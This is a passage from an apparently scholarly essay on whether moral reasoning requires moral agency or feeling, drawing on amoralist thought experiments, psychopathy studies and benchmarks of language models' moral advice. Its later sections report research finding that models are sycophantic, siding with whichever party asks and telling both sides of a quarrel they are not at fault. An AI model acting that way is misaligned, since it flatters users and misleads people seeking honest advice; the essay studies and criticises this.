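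This fits a man who learnt to argue by listening to others, but it doesn't fit every amoralist. In *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), David Brink replies that we can imagine someone who regards moral demands as genuine, not just as what his society calls moral, and still doesn't care about them. Suppose the acquaintance concludes that all the decent people he knows are wrong about lying to the dying, because what they say about it conflicts with what they say about every other lie. He can't be reporting what they call right, because he disagrees with them. Hare could answer that he is reporting what they would say if they were consistent, but that kind of report looks very much like a moral opinion.

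Smith argues that amoralists try to make moral judgements and fail. He compares them to a person blind from birth who uses colour words correctly with the help of a machine. Some philosophers think she has mastered the words, and others think nobody can master them without seeing colours. Her accuracy doesn't settle the dispute, because neither side denies it. Smith says that, in the same way, an amoralist's correct use of "right" doesn't prove that he has the concept.

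The comparison is fair, but it also shows that the woman would lose little if Smith were correct. When the blind person's machine indicates that the traffic light is red, a sensible companion stays on the pavement, whatever she believes about colour concepts. Likewise, if the acquaintance can only tell the woman what decent people would call right, she still learns something useful, provided that decent people are usually right.

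### The externalists' amoralist

Svavarsdóttir's *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999) describes two people, Virginia and Patrick. Virginia has taken risks to help a victim of political persecution, and she asks Patrick, who could help safely, to do the same. He says he has no inclination to concern himself with strangers. She tells him he has a moral obligation to help, and he agrees, but he can't be bothered. He isn't trying to avoid a sacrifice, and he shows no regret afterwards.

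Patrick may be lying to end the conversation, he may be depressed, or he may believe what he says and not care. Svavarsdóttir argues that internalists bear the burden of showing that the last explanation is impossible, because they want to rule it out in advance. She also says that such people puzzle us because we expect anyone who bothers to make moral judgements to have some commitment to morality. The puzzlement should fade once we have another reason why they make them. In the acquaintance's case, the obvious reason is that people keep asking him for advice.

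Externalists can explain why moral judgement usually comes with motivation. Brink suggests that the link depends on widely shared facts about human psychology, such as the sympathy that David Hume thought nearly everyone has. That would make moral motivation common and predictable without making it necessary. Ordinary opinion may also support externalism. Björklund and colleagues report that when the philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people without philosophical training about psychopaths, most thought that psychopaths could understand moral requirements while lacking the motivation to meet them.

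Many internalists have responded by requiring only that a moral judgement be connected to motivation at some other time or in other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an aid worker who, after 20 years, decides that she has done enough. She still judges that she ought to help the sick and poor, but the judgement no longer moves her, and she isn't depressed. Under deferred internalism, hers is still a moral judgement because it is connected to earlier ones that did move her. Under some communal versions, one indifferent person can make moral judgements as long as the people around him mostly care. If a whole community sorted acts into "right" and "wrong" much as we do, but none of its members had ever cared which was which, we might hesitate to call what they were doing morality.

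On this version, the acquaintance does make moral judgements, since he learnt his moral words from people who meant them. The program might too, because most of the people who wrote its training text cared about what they were saying, but only if it has beliefs and if learning from a community's writing is enough to belong to that community. Externalists seem to have the stronger argument about individuals, because Patrick is easy to imagine and the versions of internalism that allow for him don't support the conclusion that an indifferent adviser makes no moral judgements.

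### If moral claims express attitudes

Philosophers have cared about internalism mainly because they hoped to use it to settle whether moral judgements are beliefs. Hume's followers hold that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. If they are right, and moral judgements necessarily motivate, then moral judgements are not beliefs. Expressivists accept this conclusion. They think someone who says "you should tell him" is expressing an attitude, such as approval of telling him or a plan to tell him in such circumstances, rather than describing a moral fact.

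The inference is weaker than it looks, because internalism could be true even if moral judgements were ordinary beliefs. The philosopher Jon Tresan points out that a planet necessarily orbits a star, though nothing in the nature of a lump of rock forces it to. We just don't call it a planet unless it orbits one. Perhaps, likewise, we don't call a belief a moral judgement unless motivation accompanies it.

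If expressivism is true anyway, the acquaintance resembles someone who says "thank you" without gratitude. He uses the words correctly but lacks the attitude they conventionally express. The book differs because its author presumably had the attitude and expressed it in writing. Whether the program expresses anything depends on whether it has attitudes, or perhaps on whether it can pass on those of the people who wrote its training text.

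If there are no moral facts to track, an adviser also can't be reliable in the way a thermometer is. Modern expressivists usually say that to call a moral claim true is to endorse it. So when the woman says the program is usually right about family matters, she is partly expressing agreement with its verdicts, or with the standards it seems to follow, and she can still say it is wrong tonight.

Much of the argument still works. It is a fact on any theory that the father has no other chance to grieve, and the woman can supply the attitude behind "you owe him the truth" herself. The philosopher Peter Geach noticed that people also use moral words without expressing the attitude. Someone who says "if lying is wrong, then getting your brother to lie is wrong" has not yet condemned lying. Expressivists have worked for decades to explain how such sentences can figure in valid arguments. Any explanation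 has to allow people to follow moral inferences from premises they don't accept. If an indifferent man can do that, he can do a good deal of moral reasoning, even on a theory under which he can't make moral judgements.

### Whether understanding requires feeling

The acquaintance doesn't care about the father, but he has stubbed his toe and lost people. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, considers things that have never felt anything. A moral zombie, in this sense, is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a human moral agent does but has no experiences. It gives to charity or betrays its friends, and it feels neither pleasure nor remorse. Véliz thinks that algorithms are similar in some of the jobs they do, and argues that neither zombies nor algorithms can be moral agents:

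1. A moral agent must understand what it means to cause someone pain or pleasure.
2. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can understand this.
3. Algorithms have felt neither.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Premise 2 is based on a view of how people deliberate. When we consider doing something, we imagine how it would feel to those affected, flinch or smile at the thought, and act accordingly. We can do this without having had the same experience, as when someone who has never given birth feels for a woman in labour. But a being that has never felt pain has no experience from which to imagine someone else's. If a person asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason. For a robot that carries someone's shopping, the weight of the bags is an instruction rather than a reason. Its "values" are items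 on a list, perhaps with a number beside each.

Véliz also doubts that such a system could imitate good judgement for long. If a programmer told it not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, it would refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer would have to add an exception, and there would always be another case that nobody had foreseen. This is a serious objection to programs that follow lists of rules, but less clearly one to language models, which don't work from such a list. Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons is also less clearly true of language models. A user who gives one a new reason often gets a different answer, though Véliz could reply that the model has only received another instruction.

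Semler argues that a being could have every capacity that moral agency requires without ever having had phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of pain or of seeing red. Such a being could still store information and use it in reasoning. Action and belief don't seem to require felt experience, since drivers often press the brake without noticing, and there is nothing it feels like to believe that Switzerland is a country. Desires need not be felt either, though they often are. A teacher can want a marker so that she can write on the board without any accompanying sensation, and on a common view a desire is whatever state combines with beliefs to produce action.

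An unfeeling being would lack the first-personal side of the concept of pain. It could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Semler considers an opponent, Rodogno, who compares moral concepts to the concept of red and uses an example much like Smith's, a blind person who identifies colours with a device. Rodogno says that this person misses some of the connections between colours and moods. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even why, without feeling calmer.

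People often learn of moral reasons without feeling anything, for example by reading a description of a rights violation. To respond to these reasons, an agent only has to get the information and let it change the decision. Feeling can also interfere, since fear and self-interest distort judgement as readily as sympathy improves it. An unfeeling agent might still want other people to be well off. It might even have more desires for their sake than for its own, because it would not enjoy satisfying selfish ones.

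Semler defends the claim about understanding with examples of people who lack some particular experience. A man can understand why it matters how colleagues treat women at work. We all understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although none of us knows what that suffering is like. These cases show that understanding doesn't require having had the same experience, but Véliz already grants this in the case of childbirth. Everyone in the examples has felt some pain, so they don't cover beings with no experience at all. Semler acknowledges this gap and admits that the claim about such beings is partly speculative, because no such being with moral understanding exists.

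Semler's last example is a zombie that has hurt somebody, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. Semler asks what more we could want before holding it responsible. The example is appealing, but it describes the zombie as knowing that it did wrong. Someone who accepts premise 2 would say that it knows only that people call the act wrong. This reply applies Hare's point about inverted commas to a lack of feeling instead of a lack of motivation.

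The dispute therefore depends on premise 2. Véliz also appeals to Hume's view that belief can't motivate without sentiment, but that view doesn't establish premise 2, because the Humean theory of motivation requires a desire without requiring that it be felt. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, uses the same point to model artificial agents that endorse moral rules, defining their beliefs by the role those beliefs play and staying neutral on whether the agents are conscious. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, similarly argue that neither of John Rawls's two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, requires feeling, although they don't think any current AI system has these powers.

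"Understanding what it means to cause pain" is ambiguous. It may mean knowing what pain feels like. Premise 2 is then obviously true, but it isn't clear why an adviser needs this knowledge. It may also mean knowing that pain matters, how much it matters, and what would cause or relieve it. Judging how much it matters is the difficult part. To advise the woman well, one has to compare a night of grief with a few days of false peace, and people usually do that by imagining both. Something that had never felt anything would have to learn how much each matters from those who had. People often do this too. For example, a doctor who has never had kidney stones learns from patients to treat them as an emergency. So premise 2 seems false as a claim about giving good advice. It may still be true of caring about the person one advises, or of deserving blame for advising her badly, which is Véliz's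 main concern.

### What psychopaths know

Of the people researchers have studied, psychopaths are the closest to real amoralists. Researchers usually identify them with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, whose 20 items cover personality and behaviour, including charm, callousness, impulsiveness and crime. *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths* explains that Robert Hare, who wrote the checklist, set the threshold for a diagnosis at a score of 30.

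Much of the research uses the distinction between moral and conventional wrongs, which most children learn early. An experimenter describes a child hitting another and a child talking in class, then asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people say that hitting would still be wrong and talking would be fine. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), the psychologist James Blair gave a task of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other patients in secure psychiatric hospitals. The psychopaths did not draw the distinction, and said that even the conventional offences would be wrong with permission. They were also less likely to mention harm to the victim when explaining their answers. Blair took this as evidence of a missing emotional response to distress. He also suggested that the patients might have been trying to seem reformed, and a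 study of only ten psychopaths cannot rule out either explanation.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 prisoners with varying scores on the psychopathy checklist to sort a list of acts by whether they were morally wrong. To try to remove the incentive to look good by condemning everything, they told the prisoners that exactly half of the acts were moral violations. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts.

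*Psychopaths and blame* objects that this made the task easier, because people who are told how many acts belong in each group can use that number as well as their own judgement. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in responses, and clever people can learn how others use moral words. Higher scores on the emotional part of the checklist did predict worse sorting. The criticism is fair as a doubt about whether psychopaths grasp the distinction as other people do. For the woman, how the acquaintance acquired the skill matters less than whether it carries over to new cases, and a sorting task that gives the group sizes is weak evidence that it does.

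Other studies use dilemmas in which one person's death would save several. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010), compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers. All three groups were more willing to permit harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway trolley, than harm at close quarters, such as pushing a man in front of it, and the groups did not differ reliably. But 14 people are too few to reveal a modest difference. The experiment also didn't measure whether participants cared about right and wrong, so it supports only the first half of the title.

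Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld pooled the available studies in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (2018). They found that more psychopathic people were slightly readier to sacrifice one person for several in moral dilemmas (a correlation of roughly 0.16) and showed slightly poorer moral reasoning (roughly 0.10). Psychopathy scores account for less than 3% of the variation in people's answers to the dilemmas. Many utilitarians would also deny that being readier to sacrifice one person for several is a defect.

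Small averages can hide larger differences in opposite directions. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that the four groups of traits on the checklist were related to moral decisions in contrasting ways. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research that separates three things an ordinary dilemma cannot distinguish: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Someone who would push the man may be counting lives, or may just not mind breaking the rule against killing. People with more psychopathic traits are consistently less sensitive to norms. In several American samples they were also less sensitive to consequences, though some later studies did not find this. These results give little support to the popular image of the psychopath as a cold but excellent calculator.

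Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found in three studies that psychopathic traits impaired judgements about frightening people but hardly affected judgements about physically hurting them. Most earlier studies had asked about physical injury. The finding gives Véliz some support, because people who respond weakly to others' fear also seem to be worse at judging acts that cause it. It also gives the woman a reason for caution, since the argument she heard leaves out her father's fear, and the acquaintance may be especially unlikely to notice the omission. But the results concern impaired judgement in people who can feel, and they don't rule out learning about fear in another way.

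*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) separates the question of what is acceptable from that of what one would do oneself. As the title indicates, high levels of psychopathic traits affected only answers to the second. Roskies had earlier made a similar case using patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead. These patients reason normally about moral questions and give ordinary answers, but they often behave badly, and their skin doesn't show the usual response to emotionally charged pictures. Roskies calls them walking counterexamples to internalism. Her critics reply that they may have some motivation after all, or that they use moral words in inverted commas, to mean only what other people call right or wrong. The dispute about Patrick therefore recurs with real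 patients, because the experiments can't show which answers count as moral judgements.

Psychopaths are also an imperfect test of reasoning without moral agency because psychopathy is a matter of degree, and philosophers disagree about whether even severe psychopathy removes moral agency. Véliz follows Neil Levy in denying that psychopaths are full moral agents. Semler mentions that they may instead be bad moral agents, whose trouble lies more in governing themselves than in a lack of empathy.

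More importantly, every psychopath in these studies grew up among people who cared about right and wrong and often talked about it. The brain-damaged patients may once have cared themselves. The evidence suggests that an indifferent person can keep using moral concepts quite well after learning them, but nobody has observed a community that developed moral concepts without caring about anything. The evidence is therefore consistent with communal internalism. It also leaves open how well something could use moral concepts if it learnt them from people's words without growing up among them.

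### How ethics professors behave

Ordinary moral agents also fail to act on their moral reasoning. If good reasoning and good conduct went closely together, professional ethicists should behave better than their colleagues. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014) by surveying nearly 200 ethicists, about as many other philosophers, and slightly fewer professors from other fields, all in the United States. They asked about topics such as voting, giving to charity, staying in touch with one's mother and eating meat. They also checked some of the behaviour directly, for example by sending the professors emails that seemed to come from students and counting the replies.

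The ethicists did not behave better overall, and they answered the emails about as often as everyone else. The gap between judgement and behaviour was clearest for eating meat. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors. These differences in reported meals were too small to rule out chance.

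This makes conduct a poor guide to the quality of someone's arguments. A reader who dismissed every case for vegetarianism written by a meat-eater would miss some good ones. But it doesn't refute internalism, since an ethicist may feel slightly motivated to avoid meat and still eat it. Nor does it show that studying ethics has no effect on people, because the professors weren't randomly assigned to their subjects, and the ethicists might have behaved worse in another field. Philipp Schoenegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the study in German-speaking countries and found much the same pattern, except that the ethicists there reported eating less meat.

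## How well language models reason about moral questions

Language models have become the main test case for moral reasoning without moral agency, for three reasons. They learnt moral words only from the writing of people who cared about right and wrong, whereas psychopaths grew up among such people. Unlike an old book, a model can answer a question about a dying father that nobody has put to it before. Researchers can also give a model the same case a thousand times with one detail changed, which a person would not tolerate. How well models reason also matters in practice, because developers increasingly deploy them as moral advisers, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*.

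Language models are a test case for moral reasoning without moral agency only if they aren't moral agents. Most of the philosophers discussed so far would say that current models aren't, but some models might meet Floridi and Sanders's three conditions. Ordinary opinion seems to lie somewhere in between. According to *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, people generally think ChatGPT has more agency than a voice assistant such as Alexa, less than more autonomous systems, and hardly any capacity to feel. If models turn out to be moral agents, the experiments will still show how well models reason, but not how well a non-agent can.

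### What raters prefer

The best-known early results come from blind ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, both of which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed US adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. The 286 participants included in the analysis did not know that a computer was involved, and only seven guessed. They compared the passages in each pair on ten qualities, including which one they agreed with more and which author seemed more virtuous.

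Participants preferred GPT-4 on seven of the ten qualities, most clearly on intelligence. There was no reliable difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The effect size was large (r = −0.64, where the minus sign indicates a preference for GPT-4), but r here reflects how consistently participants leaned towards GPT-4, not how far each leaned. Someone who picked GPT-4 six times and the student four times would score −2 on a scale from −10 to +10. The median score, averaged over the ten qualities, was −1.4. So most people preferred GPT-4's passages, but by a small margin.

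The cases were also easy. Participants read about a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint and someone who wears a T-shirt to a funeral, and hardly anyone needs advice about either. The human passages were the best that 68 students on an introductory philosophy course had written, which is not a high standard for advisers.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Dillion, Mondal and colleagues first had 501 US adults rate moral explanations from a model and from other Americans. For a harder comparison, they then had 900 raters compare GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from the *New York Times* ethics column, The Ethicist. The raters scored the model's advice slightly higher.

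It is unclear what such a preference measures, because length and word choice could have influenced the ratings. GPT-4's passages in the first study were about a quarter longer than the students'. When Aharoni and colleagues later told participants that a computer had produced one passage in each pair, 80% of them identified it more than half the time, and many said that word choice and length had given it away. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes one remedy, which is to show GPT-4 a reply by the column's author, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, so that it writes advice in a similar style.

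Even when two short answers are matched for style, a rater reads each once and says which is better. These ratings have some value, because people can often recognise a good reason. But raters tend to like arguments for conclusions they already agree with, and they rarely notice what an argument leaves out. Most people who read the friend's three sentences at the hospital, for example, would probably not notice that she never mentions the father's fear. The ratings also don't measure how the adviser would handle the next case, or whether the advice changes people's minds.

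### Performance and competence

Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities take up this last problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). Joshua May, a philosopher in the group, explained the argument to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site. Studies like those above measure moral performance, but moral competence also requires a model to base its answers on the morally relevant considerations. The group objects to calling the results "moral expertise" because the term implies a competence nobody has yet tested for. They think competence matters in practice because it is probably the best evidence that a model will keep performing well once many people use it for many purposes.

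Researchers have proposed several kinds of test. The standard dilemmas and commentary on them are probably in models' training data, so the tests need unpublished cases. One example is a story about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. A model that only matched familiar words might mistake it for something else.

Researchers should also put the same question in different forms. In one case the group describes, models gave opposite answers to the same questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Researchers should vary the details too, both relevant and irrelevant. For example, lying to one's wife is usually wrong but usually fine if the lie protects her surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Moral customs also differ between cultures, and the group thinks dealing with this may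 take an international effort rather than a cleverer test.

In one sense, researchers can test whether a model gives advice on the basis of the relevant details. If its advice changes when those details change, and stays the same when irrelevant ones do, over many cases it has never met, then the relevant details are making the difference to its advice. One might object that passing a test is only more performance and can never establish competence, but we judge people in much the same way. A model could pass and still not treat those details as moral reasons, which Semler requires of a moral agent. The woman at the hospital needs only an adviser whose answer would change if her father's memory were failing.

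May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. The studies that come closest to his group's tests differ on how far off that competence is.

### Marking the reasoning

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to grade models' reasoning and not their conclusions. Fifty-three people trained in moral philosophy wrote 20 to 49 marking criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas are domestic, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked to show she cares. In others, an AI system must itself decide what to do, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get medicine to sick children.

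Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). For the hospital case, a philosopher might give +3 to "considers whether the father has said he wants to hear bad news" and −3 to "suggests sedating him so that he stops asking". A separate language model marks which criteria an answer meets, and its marks agreed fairly well, though far from perfectly, with those of human experts.

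To check that the marking didn't favour one conclusion, the researchers had two groups of experts write the best short essays they could for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, where a perfect answer scores 1. These scores are also the closest the study has to a human baseline. Since the experts earned only a little over half of the maximum, a model that scores well below 1 isn't necessarily reasoning worse than a philosopher.

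The fourteen models in the study did well at avoiding harmful advice, meeting 81% of those criteria on average. They did worst on "logical process", which means justifying how the conflicting considerations weigh against each other. The study's text gives an average of 41.5% for this, but the figures in its table average 47.9%. Individual models ranged from 27% to 65%. The friend's argument has the same weakness, since she finds the considerations but hardly explains how much weight each deserves.

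Skill in mathematics, programming and general knowledge did not predict the scores, and smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company. Chiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models write out more of their intermediate steps and so meet more criteria. These scores are for the models' working notes, not their final answers. For models whose makers keep the notes private, the researchers usually had only a generated summary, which may omit steps that would have earned marks.

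In a companion test of 150 dilemmas, models had to reason within a named moral theory. They scored highest on Kantian ethics and utilitarianism, at about 65% each, and lower on Aristotle's virtue ethics (58%) and David Gauthier's theory that morality is a bargain between self-interested people (57%). Someone who wants Aristotelian advice may therefore get weaker advice than someone who wants utilitarian advice.

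In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underrates the models. It scored the models' ordinary answers against lists of criteria written by philosophers, and no single answer is likely to mention everything relevant. So they asked newer models to write lists of criteria too. On 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6 captured 89% of what was in the philosophers' lists, while the same model's ordinary answers scored 71%.

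They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. Some combined two demands, such as requiring that an option be both suitable and humane. After two models rewrote the criteria that broke the rule, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The comparison of lists is good evidence that the models, when asked for a list, can name most of the considerations a philosopher would. The scores under the rewritten criteria are less convincing and harder to interpret. Models proposed the new wording, reviewed it and marked the answers. After the rewrite, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89, ahead of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 at 84. The likelier explanation seems to be that the rewritten criteria no longer test the difficult part of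 moral reasoning, because general remarks will satisfy general criteria. The alternative is that moral reasoning takes remarkably little capability.

The models' additions to the lists give this suspicion some support. On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, the models listed more than twice as many considerations that the other side had missed. But well over half of these were about framing the problem sensibly or being humble about uncertainty. The philosophers listed slightly more consequences and harms that the other side had missed, and many more general duties and rights. Advice such as "acknowledge that both options have costs" is sound but not much help at a bedside. Zhu and Lazar themselves say that lists of criteria can't establish whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

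### Finding what matters

Written dilemmas help the reader identify the moral problem by leaving out irrelevant details, using words like "steal" and "lie", and ending with a question about what to do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test their suspicion that this makes models look better at moral reasoning than they are.

Six models and a group of ordinary people answered the same five questions about 12 stories: which features matter morally, how much they matter, why they matter, what conclusion follows, and what else one would need to know. Nearly 600 other people then saw pairs of answers and chose the better one on each point. In the first experiment, the stories came from published collections, and every model's answers did at least as well as the human answers on all five points.

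In the second experiment, the researchers used unpublished stories, removed morally loaded words, and included irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers. This time, three of the six models did worse than ordinary people at finding the features that mattered.

The researchers analysed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each competitor a strength. If the human answers have strength 0 and a language model's answers have strength β, raters should prefer the language model's answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β)). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's β was −0.35 in the second experiment, so raters should prefer its answer 41% of the time. The table converts the other reliable differences the same way.

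| Model | Chance of beating the human answer at finding relevant features: published stories | The same: new stories with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | No reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

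The paper calls this a striking reversal, but in these terms it is modest. The human answers were also rather strong, because the researchers picked the best of several for each story but used the first answer that each model gave. If the woman at the hospital could choose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one random stranger, the result might well be different.

The cause of the drop is also unclear. Between the experiments, the researchers changed the amount of irrelevant detail and whether the models could have seen the stories in training, and the raters went from mostly North American to mostly British. The models may have done well at first because they remembered the stories, in which case they were never as good as they seemed. Or the irrelevant detail may have caused the drop, in which case they can reason about the features that matter but are worse at spotting them. The difference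 matters to the woman, because she can supply the features herself. She already knows that her father keeps asking and that her brother is dead, and she wants help weighing these facts. But she might still leave out a fact that a good adviser would have recognised as crucial.

The philosophers did no better than ordinary people on any of the five points. Perhaps training in ethics doesn't help with everyday cases, or perhaps untrained raters can't see where it helps. Either way, the result makes it hard to treat a rater's preference as a measure of expertise.

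Kilov and colleagues tested models from early 2025 and before, so their result does not show how newer models handle cluttered stories, but it is a reason to test them.

### Irrelevant details and agreeable answers

Some of the evidence that most worries researchers shows that models' moral judgements can change with details that should make no difference. Zhu and Lazar, who are otherwise optimistic, cite work from 2026 in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases that were not especially ambiguous. If the woman mentions that she is exhausted and has just had a row with the car park attendant, that might be a reason to answer her gently, but it has no bearing on what her father should be told.

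Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025). People tend to judge it worse to cause harm by acting than to allow it by doing nothing, and the models showed this tendency more strongly. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so the wording of a question could reverse their advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" both when the woman asks whether she should tell her father the news and when she asks whether she should keep it from him. Those answers fail a basic requirement of good reasoning, to treat like cases alike, because both questions are about the same case. She can check for the bias by asking both questions.

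*Language Model Moral Competence*, a survey of mostly older models by the research group MINT, describes similar instability. Twenty models choosing between two defensible options gave the same answer to reworded versions of a dilemma only 60% to 80% of the time. People also change their answers with the wording, but the survey gives no comparable figure for them, so it is hard to tell how much worse the models are.

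A further problem is sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like to hear that they are right. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng et al., 2025) presented models with each side of the same moral conflicts separately. In about half of the cases, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong. Some of this may be reasonable, since each party describes a quarrel differently and the model sees only one description, but it is unlikely that neither party is at fault in half of all quarrels.

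Suppose the woman's aunt is also in the corridor and is determined to keep the news from the dying man. She describes the same situation to the same program, makes her view plain, and gets a thoughtful argument for silence. Each argument could be good in its way, with true premises and considerations that matter. The fault is that the program's choice of argument depended on who was asking. The two women would notice this at once if they compared screens, but most people who ask for advice have nobody to compare with.

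Models also differ in how readily they take the user's side. The survey reports that, on posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly, Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 87%. Both are old models, and they can't both have been judging the same posts on their merits. However, the combined verdict of all seven models in that study came close to the human consensus, so asking several models may correct for some of their individual leanings, though not for a leaning they share.

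The wise friend can go wrong in these ways too. Friends take sides, and she also hears only the woman's version. But she was around when the brother was alive, she knows the aunt, and if she had said the opposite an hour ago, she would remember it.

### What is left of the case against understanding

Semler's doctoral thesis, finished in January 2025, includes one of the fullest arguments that language models lack moral understanding. Semler allows that many chatbots have something like the sensitivity to moral features that agency requires, though imperfectly. A system with that sensitivity would detect moral features whatever its task. If a user asked it for code to break into a website, for example, it would detect the intention as well as the programming problem. A robotic vacuum cleaner lacks this sensitivity, since it avoids people only because it avoids all objects. Semler denies,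 however, that chatbots recognise the features they detect as moral reasons.

The argument about understanding relies heavily on the claim that models can't really reason, which later systems have made outdated. Semler thought that models' failures might reflect fundamental limits. Besides the failures at long multiplication, he cites models that couldn't link two facts (such as who sang "Superstition" and who that singer's mother was), models that played chess badly, and o1, an early OpenAI system trained to work through problems step by step, which was unreliable on long planning problems. But by 2025 Chiu and colleagues were describing a model famous for its results in mathematics and programming competitions. That model still came last on logical process in their moral test, so its success at mathematics removes an argument against moral understanding but isn't evidence that models have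 it.

Semler also cites poor scores on a benchmark of moral knowledge, but this evidence was already old at the time. Kilov and colleagues refer to work from 2022 that described models' scores on ethics datasets as "super-human". But those researchers could also reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a question without changing its moral content, and the more recent results on irrelevant details suggest that this weakness has lasted. Semler mentions another study in which models' moral and legal judgements correlated with people's but differed systematically. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because models can differ from people without reasoning worse than they do.

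Some of Semler's caution about favourable results still holds. Researchers at Microsoft gave several models the Defining Issues Test, which is meant to measure how principled a person's moral thinking is by having them resolve a dilemma and pick the considerations that matter most. GPT-4 scored at about the level of graduate students. Semler replies that the training text probably included discussions of this famous test, and that the new dilemmas the researchers wrote had a familiar structure. Haas and colleagues ask for unfamiliar cases for the same reason. Semler also replies that a model can state a moral reason that didn't guide its answer. Better scores on the same kind of test can't remove that doubt, which also affects how far anyone can trust the model's verdicts.

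Semler considers the objection that all this holds machines to a standard people don't meet, since people are biased and invent reasons for their judgements afterwards. Semler replies that "human imperfection is very different from AI incapability", because people usually notice what matters and carry their moral reasoning over to new situations. This reply was more persuasive when models failed at long multiplication than it is now, when some models' answers to unfamiliar, cluttered stories beat hand-picked human answers at least 41% of the time. Current evidence suggests that both people and models are imperfect, in partly different ways.

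The remaining argument, from training, is that a model responds to what raters like and only by luck to what is right. The parallel with parental approval weakens this argument, but sycophancy supports it better than any of the tests in the thesis do. A model that backs the woman and then backs her aunt seems to respond to what each would like to hear, since what is right for the father is the same in both conversations. If developers removed this tendency, Semler could still say that the model doesn't recognise moral reasons as moral, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would test that claim.

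## When being persuaded is a reason to believe

Language models can change people's minds about moral questions, whether or not they recognise moral reasons. The woman at the hospital might read the program's three sentences and come to think she should tell her father. That looks like progress if the argument is good, but bad arguments change minds too, and being persuaded by one feels much the same as being persuaded by a good one.

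Plato's *Gorgias* gives a classic statement of the problem. The orator Gorgias boasts that if he and a doctor competed before the Assembly for the post of physician, he would get the job. Socrates makes him admit that he would be more convincing than the doctor only to people who know no medicine. It follows that an orator who knows no medicine himself can persuade such people better than a doctor can. Gorgias accepts this without embarrassment and thinks it a great comfort to need only one art instead of all of them.

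Gorgias also gives a more attractive example. When his brother, a doctor, couldn't get patients to accept treatment, Gorgias went along and talked them into it. The patients did well to listen, because his brother had already worked out what they needed. Gorgias's eloquence had nothing to do with why the treatment was right.

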